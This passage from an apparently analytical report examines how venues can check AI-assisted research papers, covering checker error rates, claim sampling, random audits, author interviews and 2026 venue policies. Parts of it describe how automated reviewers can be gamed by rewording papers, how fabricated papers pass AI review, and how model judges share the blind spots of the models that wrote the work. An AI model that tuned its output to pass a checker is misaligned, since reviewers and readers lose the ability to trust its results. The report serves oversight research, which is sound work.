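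Suppose a person needs 2.2 hours to examine each flagged paper, the average for the human reviews of interpretability projects in Bai and colleagues' study. Finding each bad paper then takes 3.3 hours of human work if 20% of papers are bad, and almost 16 hours if only 2% are. As agents improve and write fewer bad papers, the same checker requires more human work for each one found, and its false alarm rate starts to matter more than its ability to catch errors. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of good papers instead of 10%, 62% of the papers it flagged would be bad, even if only 2% of all papers were.

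Some real problems are rarer still. 机器之心 cites a Columbia University study that found at least one made-up reference in about 57 of every 10,000 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from 4 in 2023. At that rate, a checker with 10% false alarms would be right on only about 46 of 1,040 flags. A program that looks up each reference can do far better, because whether a paper exists is a matter of fact, and a person can settle a doubtful case in a minute. A low false alarm rate is much harder to achieve when checking whether an explanation goes beyond the evidence, because that takes judgment.

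### Checking a sample of the claims

Another way to save effort is to check only some of the claims in each paper. Suppose a paper makes 100 claims, five of them bad, and an auditor draws ten at random. The chance that all five bad claims escape is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

so the auditor finds at least one about 42% of the time, assuming that a bad claim is always recognizable on inspection. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to check 45 claims. If only one claim is bad, but it is the one that the conclusion depends on, a sample of ten finds it 10% of the time.

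A random sample of claims is therefore a reasonable way to detect a paper with many errors, but it is poor evidence that a paper is sound. An auditor who wants to know whether the main conclusion holds should first check the few claims it depends on, then sample from the rest. The auditor should choose the claims after the paper is submitted, because an agent that knew which ones would be checked could take care over those and neglect the others.

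### Papers written for the checker

All these figures assume that the checker still catches 80% of bad papers after authors learn what it checks for. An author who can run the checker themselves will revise until the paper passes. If a bad paper has an independent 20% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

Submitting several versions of one paper has a similar effect. ICLR (2025) reported possible cases of authors submitting slight variants of the same paper, some perhaps paraphrased by a language model, without mentioning the others.

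Venues now give authors access to AI feedback. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that authors could get comments from PAT from 11 to 18 September 2026, around the ICLR 2027 deadline, and that reviewers couldn't see them. The goals are to raise the standard of submissions and give everyone equal access to capable models. But an author can respond to a comment either by running the missing experiment or by rewording the claim until the tool no longer makes the comment, and a later reviewer can't easily tell which the author did.

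Studies suggest that rewording a paper can improve its score from an AI reviewer. Liu and colleagues cite one study in which changing only the style of papers altered their scores, and another in which AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers at rates of up to 82%.

*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 ICLR 2027 submissions and ten arXiv papers that contain blanks, "TBD" or notes that the results aren't real. One note reads, "All values are simulated placeholder results and should be replaced by actual experimental outputs." Shah found the papers with an automated search and confirmed them by hand, but cautions that the notes don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive. These crude errors are the easiest to hide, because authors will delete such phrases once they know that venues search for them. A paper with invented numbers and no note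 is much harder to catch.

### A model of authors and reviewers

Liu and colleagues describe the wider danger with a model from game theory. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and a superficial one that relies on cheap signals of quality. People or AI systems can follow any of these strategies. Let x be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are superficial. The model then has two equations:

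advantage of acceptance-oriented research = α + βy

advantage of superficial reviewing = γ + κx

Here α and γ are the advantages when nobody on the other side takes the easy option, and β and κ measure how fast those advantages grow as more of the other side takes it. The strategy with the higher payoff becomes more common over time.

In a made-up example for authors, an acceptance is worth 10 points, and producing a paper subtracts 2 points if the work is exploratory and 1 if it is acceptance-oriented. Careful reviewers accept 40% of exploratory papers and 20% of acceptance-oriented ones. Superficial reviewers accept 30% of exploratory papers and 60% of acceptance-oriented ones. With only careful reviewers, exploratory work averages 2 points and acceptance-oriented work averages 1. With only superficial reviewers, the averages are 1 for exploratory work and 5 for acceptance-oriented work.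 So α is −1 and β is 5, and acceptance-oriented work scores higher on average once more than 20% of reviews are superficial.

If AI then halves the effort that acceptance-oriented work takes, that threshold drops to 10%. If AI eliminates that effort, exploratory work loses its advantage, even when every review is careful. Making papers easier to produce can therefore change what authors do even if reviewers behave as before.

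Reviewers have a threshold too, because superficial reviewing saves more time as submissions increase. When the shares of authors and reviewers who follow bad practices are both below their thresholds, careful reviewing and exploratory research sustain each other. If both shares are above their thresholds, the bad practices reinforce each other instead. The community can then get stuck, because an author who switches alone has fewer papers accepted and a reviewer who switches alone spends more time on reviews. If only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster.

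This result depends on the assumptions that superficial reviews favor acceptance-oriented work (β > 0) and that more of that work makes superficial reviewing more attractive (κ > 0). The basic version of the model also ignores the limited number of places at a conference. Liu and colleagues chose their simulation inputs for illustration and present the model as a warning, not a forecast.

An experiment at ICML 2026 is relevant to the first assumption but doesn't settle it. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. Dudík reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. But the experiment tested limited help, not superficial reviewing, and the groups differed less than the rules intended. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a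 model, and 36.5% of the others admitted at least one use that their policy didn't allow.

The model implies that rewards for reviewers and careful audits have to be large enough to push the community back over the threshold. Smaller rewards may achieve nothing, while large ones could have a lasting effect even if they are temporary.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second checker could reduce false alarms. In the example with 2% bad papers, a second checker with the same error rates could examine the 1,140 flagged papers. If its errors were independent of the first checker's, it would flag 128 of the 160 bad papers again, but only 98 of the 980 good ones. The share of flagged papers that were bad would rise from 14% to 57%.

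A second checker could also look for what the first one missed. If two checkers each miss 20% of bad papers and their misses are independent, only 4% of bad papers would get past both, or 80 out of 2,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% would get past both, or 240. If they always miss the same papers, the second checker adds nothing, and 400 would get through.

Real checkers seem to be far from independent. The panel of nine model judges described earlier was worth about two independent votes, and the eight models in Wei and colleagues' study, even together, missed many of the human reviewers' concerns. Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 language-processing conference that accepted less than a quarter of them. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. Adding up their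 votes would only have made the wrong answer look more certain, though these models are now old.

The model that checks a paper may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. An agent that misses a flaw in a comparison will write it up confidently, and a judge built on the same model may miss the flaw too. The remedy is a checker that works differently, such as a program that matches numbers, a rerun with new seeds or a person who knows the field. These also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones.

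### Shifting the cost to producers

If papers are easier to produce than to check, a venue can make authors do more of the checking. Ma proposes that authors supply a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram whose parts are claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, connected by links such as "supports" or "contradicts". The author would record the argument once, so later readers would not have to reconstruct it from the prose. In a blueprint for the worked example, the claim that method A wins because it filters noisy labels would need a link to an experiment with the filter switched off, and a reviewer could see at once that this link is missing.

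An AI agent can generate a blueprint almost as easily as a paper, so blueprints wouldn't restore the effort that once limited the number of papers. A blueprint may also contain false links, but it is useful because a checker can examine each link separately. Ma's prototype is a proof of concept, and reducing reviewers' work is still a goal.

Limits on submissions are simpler. ICLR 2027 allows 20 papers per author, but only one for authors who have never published at a major conference in the field. People who submit only single-author papers to TMLR can send two a year, and those who share the work with co-authors or review for the journal can send more. These limits reduce the number of papers and each author's chances of getting a paper accepted by luck. They don't make any paper more reliable, and ICLR's limit forces a new author with two good papers to hold one back.

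TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the journal's editors will expect much more ambitious projects than they did a year or two ago. They will treat research that a few generic prompts could produce as a class project, below the journal's bar. This should keep out many papers that took no effort, but an ambitious project contains more experiments and code, so each paper that gets through will take longer to check.

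### Required records and random audits

Requiring logs and code would address errors that reviewers can't find from the manuscript alone. Authors with good records would have little extra work, and an agent can save its logs automatically. The requirement is less effective if the agent can edit the logs or nobody reads them. It also creates difficulties for researchers with confidential data.

A venue could audit a sample of papers instead of all of them. Suppose ICLR required every author to keep the full records and audited one paper in 20 at random. With 60,000 submissions, that would be 3,000 audits. At 2.2 hours each, they would take 6,600 hours, not counting the computing needed for reruns. Split among the previous year's reviewers, that is about 22 minutes each, a small addition to the work of writing several reviews.

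Such audits deter authors only if the penalty is large enough. If an audit exposes 80% of the bad papers it examines, a bad paper has a 4% chance of exposure, so the penalty has to be more than 25 times as large as what the author would gain from the paper. A ban can be that severe. arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would bar all of a paper's authors for a year if there is conclusive evidence that they didn't check a language model's output, such as made-up references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text. After that year, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Heavy penalties make false accusations more serious, so a person would have to confirm every finding and authors would need a way to appeal.

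Random audits also show how common bad papers are, which nobody can work out from a checker's flags without knowing its error rates. If 60 of 3,000 audited papers turned out to be bad, the true share would be about 2%, give or take half a percentage point, and the venue would know that most flags from a checker like the one above are false alarms. Any errors the audits miss would make the estimate too low.

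Checking could also continue after publication. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a “Refutations and Critiques” Track* (2025) proposes an official place for researchers to re-examine published work, including their own. Critics would presumably concentrate on papers that others rely on, where errors do the most harm. But a wrong result can spread for months before anyone corrects it, and research agents that search the literature may pick up papers that no person has examined.

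### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tried inviting authors to talk about their own submissions. The ten submissions in the trial were already headed for desk rejection, and most of the authors could not answer basic or technical questions about their work, according to TMLR's introduction to Shah's post *Asking Authors About Their Own Papers*.

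According to 机器之心, one author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment, which left seven interviews. The questions ranged from what a symbol meant to why the authors had designed an experiment as they did. Three authors couldn't answer even the basic questions. Another three could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details. Two of those who failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which an AI-text detector classified as entirely AI-generated.

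Only one author answered everything, and that author admitted that one of the paper's main conclusions contained a major error. So understanding a paper doesn't guarantee that its conclusions are right, though here it may have made the error easier to establish and correct. TMLR rejected all ten papers but allowed this author to resubmit after fixing the error or narrowing the conclusion.

The trial can't show how common such authors are, because Shah chose the ten papers informally from those the editors already considered weak. Dealing with eight papers took 20 to 25 hours, even with a language model's help in understanding them. At that rate, 60,000 submissions would need at least 150,000 hours.

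An automated version might cost far less. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol generate eight questions about a paper, such as why a design choice was appropriate when the paper doesn't explain it, or under what conditions the method would fail. Each of 31 researchers took the supervised 15-minute test twice, once on one of their own papers and once on an unfamiliar one.

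The scores separated the two kinds of paper with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a random score on a person's own paper would beat a random score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions barely separated them, with an AUC of about 0.60, because participants could search the PDF for the answers. 机器之心 reports that the lowest error rate was about 20%, so roughly one genuine author in five might fail. If 900 of 1,000 authors understood their papers, 180 of them would fail unfairly, more than the 100 authors the test is meant to find.

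Payan and colleagues therefore warn against treating a poor result as proof of a violation. People may also fail because a co-author did that part of the work or because the grading is too rigid. The comparison also used papers the participants had never seen, whereas someone who submits an AI-written paper has time to study it first. Such preparation would be welcome if it led that person to find the paper's errors.

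From January 2027, TMLR will nevertheless ask some authors to take an automated interview with this system, which Shah helped to develop, before their submissions go to full review. The interviews may deter people from submitting work they haven't read, and they give an AI-written paper a human who can answer for it. They can't replace an audit of the files because, as Payan and colleagues point out, a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence.

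### What venues require in late 2026

Most current rules concern who is responsible for a paper, whether authors disclose their use of AI, and how many papers they submit. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026. For 2027 it allows AI-generated content if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) announced measures against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme.

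Venues are also adding AI to the review process. According to AISTATS's *Call for Papers* for 2027, authors will receive an AI review together with the human ones. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools that CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, is piloting while keeping people responsible for the process. Since July, every TMLR submission has received one AI review, which covers only soundness and makes no recommendation.

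Payan and colleagues reviewed policies from conferences, journals and professional bodies, and found that many require authors to verify generated code and analyses, and that some publishers forbid using AI to fabricate or materially alter data and results. These rules govern authors' conduct, but none of the common rules they summarise requires authors to submit the logs of every run, which would be needed to check for post-hoc selection.

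The gap is clearest at TMLR, because the most important question in its *Acceptance Criteria* is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, which is also the subject of this report. If the evidence falls short, authors can either add more or reduce the claims. But TMLR says only that authors "may" upload code with the final version of an accepted paper, so a reviewer, human or AI, may have to judge the evidence from the manuscript alone.
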